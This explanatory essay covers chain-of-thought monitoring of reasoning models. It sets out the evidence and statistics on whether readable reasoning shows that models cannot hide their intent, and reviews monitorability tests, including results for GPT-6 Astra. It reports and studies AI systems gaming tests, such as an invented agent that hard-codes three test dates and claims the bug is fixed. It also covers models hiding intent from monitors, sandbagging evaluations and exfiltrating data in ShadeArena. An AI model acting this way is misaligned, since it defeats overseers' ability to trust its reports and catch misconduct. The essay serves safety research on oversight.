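# When readable AI reasoning is taken as proof that models cannot hide their intent

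## Written reasoning and its use as safety evidence

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question or takes an action. In most current models, the CoT looks like a person's rough notes, with partial results, doubts and changes of plan. Because people can read it, developers, researchers and journalists have come to use it as evidence about safety. They hope that if a model were planning to cheat or deceive, the plan would appear in the CoT.

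Chains of thought are older than reasoning models. Users of ordinary chat models used to add "think step by step" to a prompt, and the model would include some steps in its reply. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why a reasoning model's chain of thought might be more revealing. A chat model's steps are part of its answer, so they are trained to look helpful and harmless like the rest of it. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the results, and training makes the kinds of text that tended to precede high scores more likely. If the program scores only the final answer, this training favours chains of thought that help produce a high-scoring answer, whether or not they look respectable. OpenAI compares such a chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody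 punishes. The comparison holds only while developers leave the chain of thought out of the scoring, and they could start including it at any time.

A monitor is a person or system that reads a model's chain of thought, its actions or both to detect misbehaviour. It is usually a second language model, which receives the text and a question, such as "Did this agent cheat on its tests?", and returns a verdict. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or pass the case to a person. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger model working on programming tasks. They found that reading the reasoning could catch cheating far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. The reasoning was often blunt. OpenAI reported that models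 planning to subvert a task would write "Let's hack".

Such monitors are now in daily use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one that reviews the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's own coding agents after each session and refers suspicious cases to human reviewers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. This is a developer's guess about what would have happened, but it shows how much developers now rely on written reasoning as safety evidence.

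### One transcript, four questions

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that reads dates, and provides tests the function should pass. The chain of thought below is invented, but it resembles the published examples.

> The leap-year test still fails. To fix this properly I'd have to rewrite how the parser handles February, and that would affect everything else. Wait, the test only checks three dates. I could return the right answer for those three and leave the rest. That isn't what they asked for, and any other leap year will still break, but all the tests will pass. I'll do that and say the bug is fixed.

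The agent then writes the three dates into the code and tells the programmer that the bug is gone. A monitor could easily catch this by reading the reasoning, but the closing message alone would give it no evidence.

The leap-year transcript is readable, and nobody asked the model to make it so or gave it a reason to do otherwise. This is *default legibility*, meaning how readable and informative the chain of thought is when nothing pushes the model to hide anything. Default legibility is fairly easy to measure. Davies and Bearman propose a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model applies the scale, and researchers have checked its grades against human ones. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt that lets any capable language model do the grading. The leap-year transcript would get full marks, but some real transcripts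 would not. Davies and Bearman note that frontier models sometimes drift away from standard English, and that OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside the excerpts in a recent report on misbehaving agents.

Whether the text accurately reflects what happened inside the model is a separate question, which researchers call *faithfulness*. The reason given in the transcript for the shortcut is that a proper repair would affect everything else. That may have decided the matter, or the model's internal computation may have determined the three dates before it produced any text, with the complaint about February added afterwards as a justification. Closer reading can't show which happened. A researcher has to intervene, for instance by deleting the sentence about the rewrite, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether it still takes the shortcut. Even that would catch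 only some failures. Davies and Bearman also list text that helps the model carry out a computation without describing it, and text that carries a hidden code in its wording, and they call for a different test for each.

An unfaithful transcript can still be useful to a monitor, since it can show that a model took a shortcut even if the stated reason is a rationalisation. Conversely, a monitor can have the full reasoning and still misjudge it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a jury of three language models graded other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the full reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers rejected 34 of the analyses as incorrect, but the jury labelled only 4 of those incorrect. A human expert working from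 the same material agreed with the original reviewers much more closely than the jury did. The sample is small and the task was to spot technical errors, so the result shows nothing about hidden intent, but it does show that readable text is of limited use to a monitor that can't judge it. For this reason researchers speak of *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can infer a specified property of a model's behaviour from what it sees. OpenAI calls this two-sided because it depends on the monitor as much as on the model being observed.

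*Propensity to conceal* is how often a model tries to keep its intent out of its chain of thought. The model made no such attempt in the leap-year transcript, but that is only one observation. To estimate a rate, a researcher would run the task a thousand times, pick out the runs in which the model hard-coded the dates, and count how many of those had reasoning that covered it up. A run in which the model takes the shortcut without mentioning it may not be an attempt at hiding, because writing three dates into a file takes very little thought and the model may not have needed written reasoning to do it.

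*Ability to conceal* is whether the model could keep its intent out of the text, if it tried, and still carry out the task. The transcript provides no evidence about this ability because the model didn't try to hide its intent. To test it, a researcher has to ask the model to hide something, or reward it for doing so, and check whether it succeeds.

A model may be able to hide its plans without being inclined to, or it may try to hide them and fail. Davies and Bearman make the first point about chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, which is how often a model obeys instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. They write that a model with good control over its chain of thought need not use it to obscure anything, though such control is probably a strong prerequisite for doing so.

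### The case for monitoring, and its conditions

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) is the best-known argument for relying on readable reasoning. The position paper's authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several independent research groups, and its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The press later restated its claims more boldly, but the paper describes readable reasoning as an opportunity and spends much of its length on how developers might lose it.

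The opportunity to read AI models' reasoning came as a surprise. In the recorded talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers, so that people could judge them only by their behaviour. Today's models turned out better than that in two ways.

One reason to treat written reasoning as safety evidence is that models need it for hard enough tasks. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The computation for each token passes up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from a high layer can feed into high layers at later tokens, but they can reach lower layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack like any other text. A chain of steps too long for one pass through the stack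 therefore has to go through the written text at some point, so the chain of thought serves as working memory.

This part of the argument concerns only where the information must go. A person might still be unable to understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't, because their early training on human writing leaves them with a strong habit of using language as people do. They use the name "externalized reasoning property" for the combined claim that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory and that humans can, by default, understand it. The claim about working memory is the stronger of the two because it follows from the architecture, while readability is a habit that training produced and that more training might change.

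Korbak and colleagues also say that the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning is written down. A model might write down the harmless part and do the incriminating part without writing it down. They think long reasoning is likely to be necessary for sabotage, or for a model to copy its own weights out of the developer's control, where planning and avoiding detection matter. They leave open whether other serious harms require it.

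The other favourable fact is what Korbak and colleagues call the propensity to think out loud. Models often write down their reasoning even when they could do the task without writing it down. This is a habit, and a model could lose it without becoming inclined to conceal anything. Published examples include agents that wrote "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how many such catches came from necessity and how many from habit. The difference matters a good deal, because when a catch depends on habit, there is no assurance that the next model will write down the same reasoning. The leap-year shortcut is almost certainly a catch of this kind.

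Models may write out their reasoning from necessity or from habit, and either could weaken. Models need written reasoning less as they manage more steps internally, and the need might largely vanish in designs that pass reasoning along as numbers instead of words. Almost everything developers do in training can affect the habit. Reinforcement learning on a larger scale may pull the text away from legible English, because only results count. Grading the chain of thought directly, for length, style or inoffensiveness, may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, and OpenAI warned in March 2025 that models under strong pressure of this kind can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. Training the final answers to look good can also affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. A developer who keeps using a monitor to find and repair loopholes in the training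 tasks may, over several training runs, end up favouring whatever the monitor misses.

Some of this has since happened. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported, in a passage that Davies and Bearman quote, "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It also reported that the model can do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. The argument from necessity, the stronger of the two, therefore applies to fewer tasks than it did when the position paper appeared.

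### What developers were asked to do

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards (the safety documents released with a model), and consider the scores when making decisions about training and release. A developer might, for example, return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. They also thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model much better aligned.

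They also suggested what to measure. Researchers could have a language model rate how clear the reasoning is, test how much a model can do without writing any, alter the text and see whether the answer changes, or count how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in staged tasks. The paper that people cite most often for the value of readable reasoning therefore left open whether models can obscure their reasoning on purpose, listing it as a research question and suggesting that researchers stress-test for it. They also warned that where a task doesn't require thinking out loud, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety", and that developers should avoid creating a false sense of safety.

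Six months later the idea had become something like an industry position. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies fund through membership fees and oversee through a board of their own representatives (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). In December 2025 the board had members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025). The following month the Forum published a short brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which repeats the necessity argument and calls CoT monitoring valuable but no "silver bullet". The brief recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature.

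The brief adds little evidence that the argument is sound. It takes the necessity argument from the position paper, several of whose authors worked for the Frontier Model Forum's member firms. It does establish that the largest developers were willing to endorse the idea jointly. Their commitment is conditional, since two of the four norms open with "all else equal" and the Forum adds that other considerations may override them. OpenAI, a member, released GPT-6 Astra eight months later while acknowledging its reduced monitorability. Davies and Bearman read this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

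The tests the brief recommends may also miss the danger it describes. The Frontier Model Forum says that highly advanced models "may eventually learn to deliberately hide their intentions", but the evaluations it wants would measure the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of a model's chain of thought. A model could do well on all of these in ordinary use, where it has nothing to hide, and still be able to write innocent-looking reasoning when it has a reason to. The leap-year agent might be such a model, and nothing in its frank transcript would rule that out.

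## From "no concealment seen" to "unable to conceal"

The leap-year agent gave its shortcut away in its own reasoning. How reassuring that is depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Claims about readable reasoning come in four levels, each stronger than the last:

1. The transcripts that people read were readable.
2. The model's reasoning is readable in ordinary use.
3. It stays readable when somebody asks or rewards the model to hide it.
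4. The model is unable to hide its intent.

Anyone who has read the transcripts can vouch for level 1. Each step up from there needs a further premise.

Moving from 1 to 2 requires a representative sample, which the transcripts in papers and news stories are not. Developers pick them because they are striking, and if a monitor caught a model by its reasoning, the reasoning must have been clear enough for the monitor to follow. Researchers can fix this fairly easily by grading transcripts drawn at random from real use, and repeating this for each new model.

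Moving from 2 to 3 is justified only if researchers tested the model when it had a reason to hide something. Ordinary use seldom provides such a reason. OpenAI says the reasoning of today's models is generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warns that evaluations could overestimate safety if agents become able to obscure their reasoning when they know about a monitor. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) stress-tested models from several developers. With little or no pressure, the models concealed a hidden goal less than 1% of the time, but some of them did so far more often under strong prompting.

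The step from 3 to 4 holds only if the test drew out everything the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failure to conceal is therefore weak evidence of inability, since the prompt may have been poor or the model may not have tried. Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argue that no test can set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it. Benchmark scores often keep rising when researchers rerun the tests on the same underlying model. Barnett and Thiergart add that this problem matters less for misuse, which depends only on the capabilities people can draw out. A misaligned system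 acting on its own might use an ability its evaluators never found, such as hiding its intent.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes the usual view that a claim of inability is only as good as the effort made to elicit the ability. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, argues that a model in wide use must get every kind of help a prompt could contain before its failure counts as inability, because it will probably come across descriptions of evasion methods, including the research papers about them. Even then, a model that can hide its reasoning might deliberately fail the test, a form of sandbagging, and Schulz notes that nobody has yet shown that the proposed remedies work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, advises testers who may be less intelligent than the model to distrust the results of such tests unless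 they already trust the model, which would make the tests of little use for establishing trust.

Mowshowitz also questions how much a sound negative result would cover. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and takes this to suggest that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Mowshowitz replies that a task can need written reasoning without needing *incriminating* written reasoning. A model might work through the innocent parts of a harmful task in plain English, and a monitor looking for signs of harm would find nothing.

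### What clean transcripts rule out

Suppose a second agent takes the same shortcut with the leap-year function, but its reasoning describes an ordinary repair. Somebody who checks the code might notice the three dates, but somebody who reads only the reasoning will count the run as clean. A failed attempt at concealment can show up in a sample of transcripts, while a successful one looks like an honest run. A reader could therefore go through thousands of transcripts without seeing a model hide its intent, even if the model hides it well.

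Schulz points out that in safety arguments from CoT monitoring, the absence of certain thoughts from the text counts as strong evidence that the model doesn't have them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that failing to see something is always some evidence that it isn't there, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely we would be to see it if it were there. Fossils form rarely, so a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence that no creature filled it.

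As an example, suppose a model either has a hidden aim or doesn't, and is either able or unable to conceal one. Before anyone reads a transcript, the four combinations are equally likely. Suppose also that the tasks give a model with a hidden aim occasion to reason about it, that a model that can conceal its aim always does, and that the reader notices everything in the transcript.

| Case | Chance before reading | Clean transcripts? | Chance after reading |
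|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, able to conceal | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Hidden aim, unable to conceal | 1/4 | No | 0 |
| No hidden aim, able to conceal | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| No hidden aim, unable to conceal | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |

Every transcript is clean. This rules out a model that has a hidden aim and can't conceal it, and the other three cases remain equally likely. The chance of a hidden aim has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, so the transcripts are mildly reassuring about what the model is trying to do. But the chance that the model is able to conceal has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so it is a mistake to cite these transcripts as evidence that it can't.

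Clean transcripts raise the chance that the model can conceal its aims, because the only case they rule out is one in which it can't. The same holds for any other starting probabilities, although the rise may be tiny. If a model has a 1% chance of having a hidden aim and, independently, a 50% chance of being able to conceal one, clean transcripts halve the chance of a hidden aim to about 0.5% and raise the chance of the ability to only 50.25%.

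These numbers depend on the assumptions. If a model that can conceal its hidden aim still reveals it half the time, clean transcripts lower the chance of a hidden aim to 1/5 and put the chance of the ability to conceal at 3/5. If the tasks never involve the hidden aim, all four cases produce clean transcripts, so the reader learns nothing about the aim or the ability.

Treating clean transcripts as a sign of guilt would also be a mistake. Yudkowsky's example is the California politician Earl Warren, who told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". A secret network might well hold back for a while, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network. Similarly, a model with no hidden aim is at least as likely to produce clean transcripts as one with an aim it may or may not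 be able to hide.

Some alignment researchers do draw the modest conclusion about aims. In the post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, one researcher considers models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning shows no trace of scheming (performing well in training to protect long-term goals) in regular training environments. Partly for this reason, and partly because of arguments about what training is likely to produce, the researcher now puts the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers at about 15%, down from about 25%. (In the example above, clean transcripts would lower 25% to 14% if there were an even chance that the model could conceal its aims, but the researcher didn't calculate it that way.) A commenter objected that one OpenAI model reasons at great length about how it will be graded. The researcher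 replied that those examples came from environments designed to invite scheming-like behaviour, and agreed to add the words "in regular training environments". They were therefore disagreeing about which transcripts the claim covered, which is the premise needed to get from level 1 to level 2.

### How rare could hidden misbehaviour be?

A developer with a clean record might drop the claim of inability and say only that hidden misbehaviour is rare. Medicine has a standard rule for such claims, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If none of *n* patients suffers a complication, and *n* is above 30, one can be 95% confident that the chance of one is at most 3/*n*. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim that the death rate is at most 1%,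 but not that it is zero.

The rule works only if the surgeon would notice the complication. A monitor misses some cases, so the formula has to include its recall *r*, the share of real cases that it flags. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs. Each run then has a chance *pr* of producing a correct flag. The chance of no flags in *n* independent runs is (1 − *pr*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*npr*) and falls to 5% when *npr* is about 3. So if no runs are flagged, *p* is at most roughly 3/(*nr*) with 95% confidence.

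For 10,000 runs without a flag, a recall of 0.9 gives an upper limit on the rate of hidden misbehaviour of 0.033%, or about one run in 3,000. With a recall of 0.05, the limit is 0.6%, or about one run in 170. If recall were 0.0003, the limit would reach 100%, and the absence of flags would be compatible with hidden misbehaviour in every run.

Recall here has to mean recall on *concealed* cases, which researchers can't measure from ordinary use. Suppose reviewers collect 100 known cases of misbehaviour from real use, and the monitor flagged 90 of them, so they report a recall of 0.9. Those 100 include only cases that somebody recognised, often by reading the reasoning. Cases that fooled both the monitor and the reviewers are left out, so the reported recall would be 0.9 whether there were none or a thousand. To measure recall on concealed cases, researchers have to stage misbehaviour they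 know about in advance and have the model try to hide it.

Collecting more transcripts doesn't solve this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) aims to bound the chance of failures testers haven't seen, even when the system that labels failures makes mistakes. The method requires that system to eventually detect every kind of failure. If it can never detect one kind, testers won't find it however long they run the model. A reader of chains of thought could be permanently unable to detect well-hidden intent. Adding a second reader to check the first may not help either, because the second has its own blind spots, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* points out.

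The formula also assumes independent runs drawn from the conditions that matter. If a hidden aim would affect behaviour only when the model had access to its own weights, 10,000 routine coding tasks would not reveal it. Even a very low limit applies only to how often the model misbehaves, so a model that could hide its intent perfectly but never had a reason to would pass with a true rate of zero.

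### When a model misbehaves openly

An agent that writes "Let's hack" in its reasoning hasn't shown that it is unable to hide its intent. A model that could hide its intent might write the same thing if it didn't know that anyone read its reasoning. Such a transcript can still look like better evidence of inability than a clean one, because the model had something to hide. Nick Andresen's essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* goes too far when it describes an AI caught because it was "neurologically incapable of scheming silently". Andresen compares the situation to a museum whose would-be thieves are compelled to file their plans with the security desk. The essay also describes how some models' reasoning is becoming harder to read, so Andresen doesn't claim that reasoning will always expose scheming.

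When a model cheats and reasons about it openly, we learn that it did not hide its intent on that occasion. How strongly this counts as evidence that it can't hide its intent depends on the probability, *q*, that a model able to hide would have done so. If we start from even odds that the model is able, one open cheat lowers that chance to (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*). If the model had a strong reason to hide, so that *q* is 0.9, the chance drops from 50% to 9%. If it had almost no reason, and *q* is 0.01, the chance drops only to 49.7%. It would take about 230 independent incidents with *q* at 0.01 to match one with *q* at 0.9, and they probably wouldn't be independent, because the same lack of motive could explain all of them.

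The coding agents that Baker and colleagues studied wrote openly about cheating until training pressure led them to hide it, a result that Mowshowitz stresses in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Their earlier openness was poor evidence of whether they could learn to conceal their intent.

Even a test in which models deliberately scheme may not show why they reveal their plans. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models told to scheme wrote out their plans in their reasoning nearly 100% of the time. METR suggests they may have done so because the prompt gave them the plans explicitly and their training had taught them to think such things through, rather than because they were unable to hide them. METR doesn't assume the result would hold for models with subtler goals or models whose reasoning developers had trained against a monitor.

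### The reverse error

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is inclined to hide its reasoning because it did so when instructed. Such a test shows that the model can hide its reasoning, but because the researchers supplied the motive, they can't use the result to estimate how often the model would conceal anything in ordinary work.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) expresses the distinction as a conditional probability. Capability tests help estimate the chance of an unacceptable outcome *given that* the AI will scheme. The overall risk from scheming is this chance multiplied by the chance that the AI will scheme, which a concealment test doesn't measure. Suppose a concealment test raises the estimate of the conditional chance from 10% to 80%. The overall risk is still only 0.008% if one model in 10,000 would scheme, but it is 16% if one in five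 would.

OpenAI makes this distinction for Astra. It says that its findings on evasion came largely from evaluations in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in alignment evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI later added to the system card's change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

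People have overextended research on faithfulness in a similar way. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that chains of thought aren't always faithful, but objects to the conclusion that reading them is useless. Even if a model is able to hide its intent, a monitor can still catch the model whenever it doesn't do so.

We can be less confident about a model's propensity if it is able to conceal, because that ability lowers the recall in the zero-flag formula. If a developer with 10,000 clean runs discovers that its monitor catches 5% of concealed cases instead of 90%, the upper limit on hidden misbehaviour rises from 0.033% to 0.6%. The discovery is no reason to think the model has misbehaved more often, and the true rate could still be zero.

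## What tests in ordinary use show

To support a claim about ordinary use (level 2), researchers have to establish what the model did in each run, and then check how often someone reading its reasoning could have worked that out. A collection of clear transcripts is not enough to support such a claim.

In early tests of this kind, researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, then picked out the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. If the chain of thought didn't mention the hint, they counted it as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues in a prompt could steer language models without appearing in their explanations, and several teams ran similar tests on reasoning models in 2025. Researchers disagree about what such an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues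 that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The omission matters for monitoring either way because, as *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors.

### How OpenAI tests monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI released a much broader set of tests, which Guan and colleagues describe in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The set has 13 evaluations, run in 24 environments. In each one a model does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the correct one. The evaluations follow three designs, which differ in how the researchers know the correct answer.

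In an *intervention* test, researchers change one thing about the task and see whether the model's answers shift. The old hint tests work this way. If the model gives the hinted answer much more often when the hint is there, the hint must be affecting its answers, and the monitor should be able to find signs of that in the reasoning.

A *process* test uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list these solutions in advance. A model that solves the problem must have used one of them, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

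An *outcome-property* test starts from something measurable in the finished work. The leap-year agent would be an example, because a program can confirm that its code handles the three tested dates and fails on other leap years. Once the researchers know that the agent cheated, they check whether the monitor can find evidence that the agent intended to cheat.

These tasks are staged, so they aren't a random sample of real use. Their advantage is that the researchers know the right answer, even when the reasoning looks innocent.

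### The g-mean² score

A monitor that flags every run will catch every cheat, so recall alone is a poor measure. OpenAI combines recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), with the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of innocent runs that the monitor correctly clears. The score is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, hence the name g-mean², and this is simply their product:

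g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything has a TNR of 0 and scores 0, while one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25.

Intervention tests have two kinds of innocent run. Either the hint was present and made no difference, or there was no hint at all. The second kind is easier for a monitor to clear, and pooling the two could make a poor monitor look good. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, give the formula for this case, following Guan and colleagues:

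g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR with the change × TNR without it)

In one of their own tests, a passing remark sometimes changed a model's choice between two products. The monitor caught 16.2% of the cases in which the remark changed the choice. It cleared 97.1% of the runs in which the remark changed nothing and 99.4% of the runs with no remark. The square root of 0.971 × 0.994 is 0.982, so the score is 0.162 × 0.982, or 0.159. That is lower than the coin's score, even though a flag from this monitor is much stronger evidence that the remark changed the choice than a coin landing heads, because missed cases lower the score very heavily.

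The score also doesn't account for how common misbehaviour is. A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of cheating runs and 90% of honest ones gets a fairly high score of 0.81. If 10 runs in 10,000 involve cheating, it will flag 9 of them, along with 999 honest ones.

### Reasoning length, training and model size

OpenAI found most of the reasoning models it tested "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Duzan and Stickland put the average score for the test suite at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and final answers alone. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, the test with the worst results, which measures whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

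Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI tried to use this by asking models follow-up questions after they had finished, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The questions improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the models' reasoning before they answered the follow-up, and monitors that saw only the answer gained less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

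The findings on reinforcement learning are more tentative. OpenAI followed only two of its large training runs and found that, on average, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. But it fell on some tasks where the model could manage with less reasoning, such as science questions that came with a hint. The model's chains of thought on these tasks also became shorter over training. OpenAI doesn't rule out a general decline in monitorability in much larger runs.

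OpenAI trained models of different sizes, using about a hundred times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning. A small model that reasons at length can be about as capable as a large one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. Running the small model for longer takes more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Some of the pattern may be chance, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model was far from the trend.

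### GPT-6 Astra on the same tests

Nine months later OpenAI ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra, adding three newer environments. It calls the conditions non-adversarial, meaning that it did nothing to change the signals Astra gave to the monitors. (When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, it was much better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.)

On average across the tests, Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out or weakened evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI thinks Astra has less need to write its reasoning down and also a weaker tendency to do so.

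Comparing the two models at equal lengths helps to explain the drop, but it makes Astra look better than it does in ordinary use, where the model writes its usual amount. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote far less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

In two environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it reasoned at length, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. When a change to the task shifted its answers, the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as a normal way to organise the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing the rule. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate, and an unprompted euphemism is weak evidence of an attempt to hide anything, but it still makes the model harder to monitor.

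The UK AI Security Institute, which also tested Astra, found that people could generally understand its raw reasoning, though the style was compressed and more phrases had no clear meaning. Someone grading default legibility could therefore rate the reasoning Astra did write fairly well, even though a monitor looking for a particular fact found less evidence to use.

Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with Sol. OpenAI read the individual runs and found that the reasons varied. On a set of health questions and a set of encoded science questions, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, which is a real improvement. In another environment, the difference came mostly from two cases in which Sol's long reasoning had confused the monitor.

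In ShadeArena, the most instructive case, an agent carries out a harmful side task alongside a legitimate one. Astra and Sol both smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them more clumsily, so the monitor caught it more often. OpenAI says Astra "did not have lower obfuscation intent", yet anyone who saw only how often each model was caught might have concluded that Astra was more honest. The label "non-adversarial" is also a little loose here, since the agents were already trying to hide something.

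Even so, monitors that had access to everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

### Influences that go unmentioned

Suppose a user asks a model to choose between two email services and mentions in passing that one company lobbies against open-source software. The model recommends the other company, and its reasoning mentions only storage and spam filters. Nobody asked the model to keep quiet about the lobbying, and it broke no rule, but its reasoning is a poor guide to why it made the choice.

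Duzan and Stickland tested seven reasoning models on cases like this. They recorded what each model did by default, added an irrelevant detail, and picked out the cases where the model's behaviour changed. The detail was usually a remark by the user, but in the exam questions it was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier examples. A monitor that had been told exactly what to look for then checked for signs of the detail's influence. In a matched version of each task, the user explicitly told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had.

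| Task | Recall, detail given in passing | Recall, model told to use and conceal it | g-mean², in passing | g-mean², told to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 16% | 62% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or poems | 57% | 68% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 19% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Writing code with a free choice of library | 93% | 94% | 0.81 | No reliable estimate |

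The monitor missed most of the influence on two of the tasks but almost none on the coding task. A developer who had tested only coding would have been badly misled about the other tasks.

More surprisingly, the monitor did better when the models were told to conceal the influence. A model tends to mention such instructions in its reasoning, where the monitor can find them, whereas a passing remark may influence the answer without coming up. The monitor also raised more false alarms in the runs with these instructions, so part of the advantage is illusory. Measured by g-mean², the false alarms cancelled nearly all of the gain in recall on the rating task, but a clear advantage remained on the other two tasks where a comparison is possible. Good results under instructions to hide therefore can't replace a test of ordinary use.

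The influence was apparently missing from most of the reasoning text, so a weak monitor doesn't seem to explain the missed cases. Duzan and Stickland tried five monitors with different models and prompts, and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. On the choice between two options, this caught only 27% of the cases with a passing remark, compared with 88% of those with an order to conceal. For the three Claude models, the monitors had only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. But recall on this task was 40% or less for every model, including the four whose full reasoning was available.

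When the system prompt asked models to focus on practical factors, as a developer might do to reduce bias, recall on the two-option choices fell from 16% to 5%, but the remarks changed the models' choices almost as often as before.

Recall improved when the models had to reason in writing to be influenced at all. Duzan and Stickland replaced some of the remarks with long chains of company ownership, which a model had to trace to find which option was connected to the wrongdoing. Recall on those cases rose from 12% to 51%. This fits the argument from necessity, though the monitor still missed about half of the cases, and the stronger Claude models didn't need written reasoning until the chains were much longer.

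The influences in these tests are mostly small biases, and a model swayed by a remark about lobbying may not be trying to hide anything. The results are therefore weak evidence about sabotage or how prone models are to conceal things. But they count against any general claim that a monitor can learn what drove a decision from readable reasoning.

### What a high score supports

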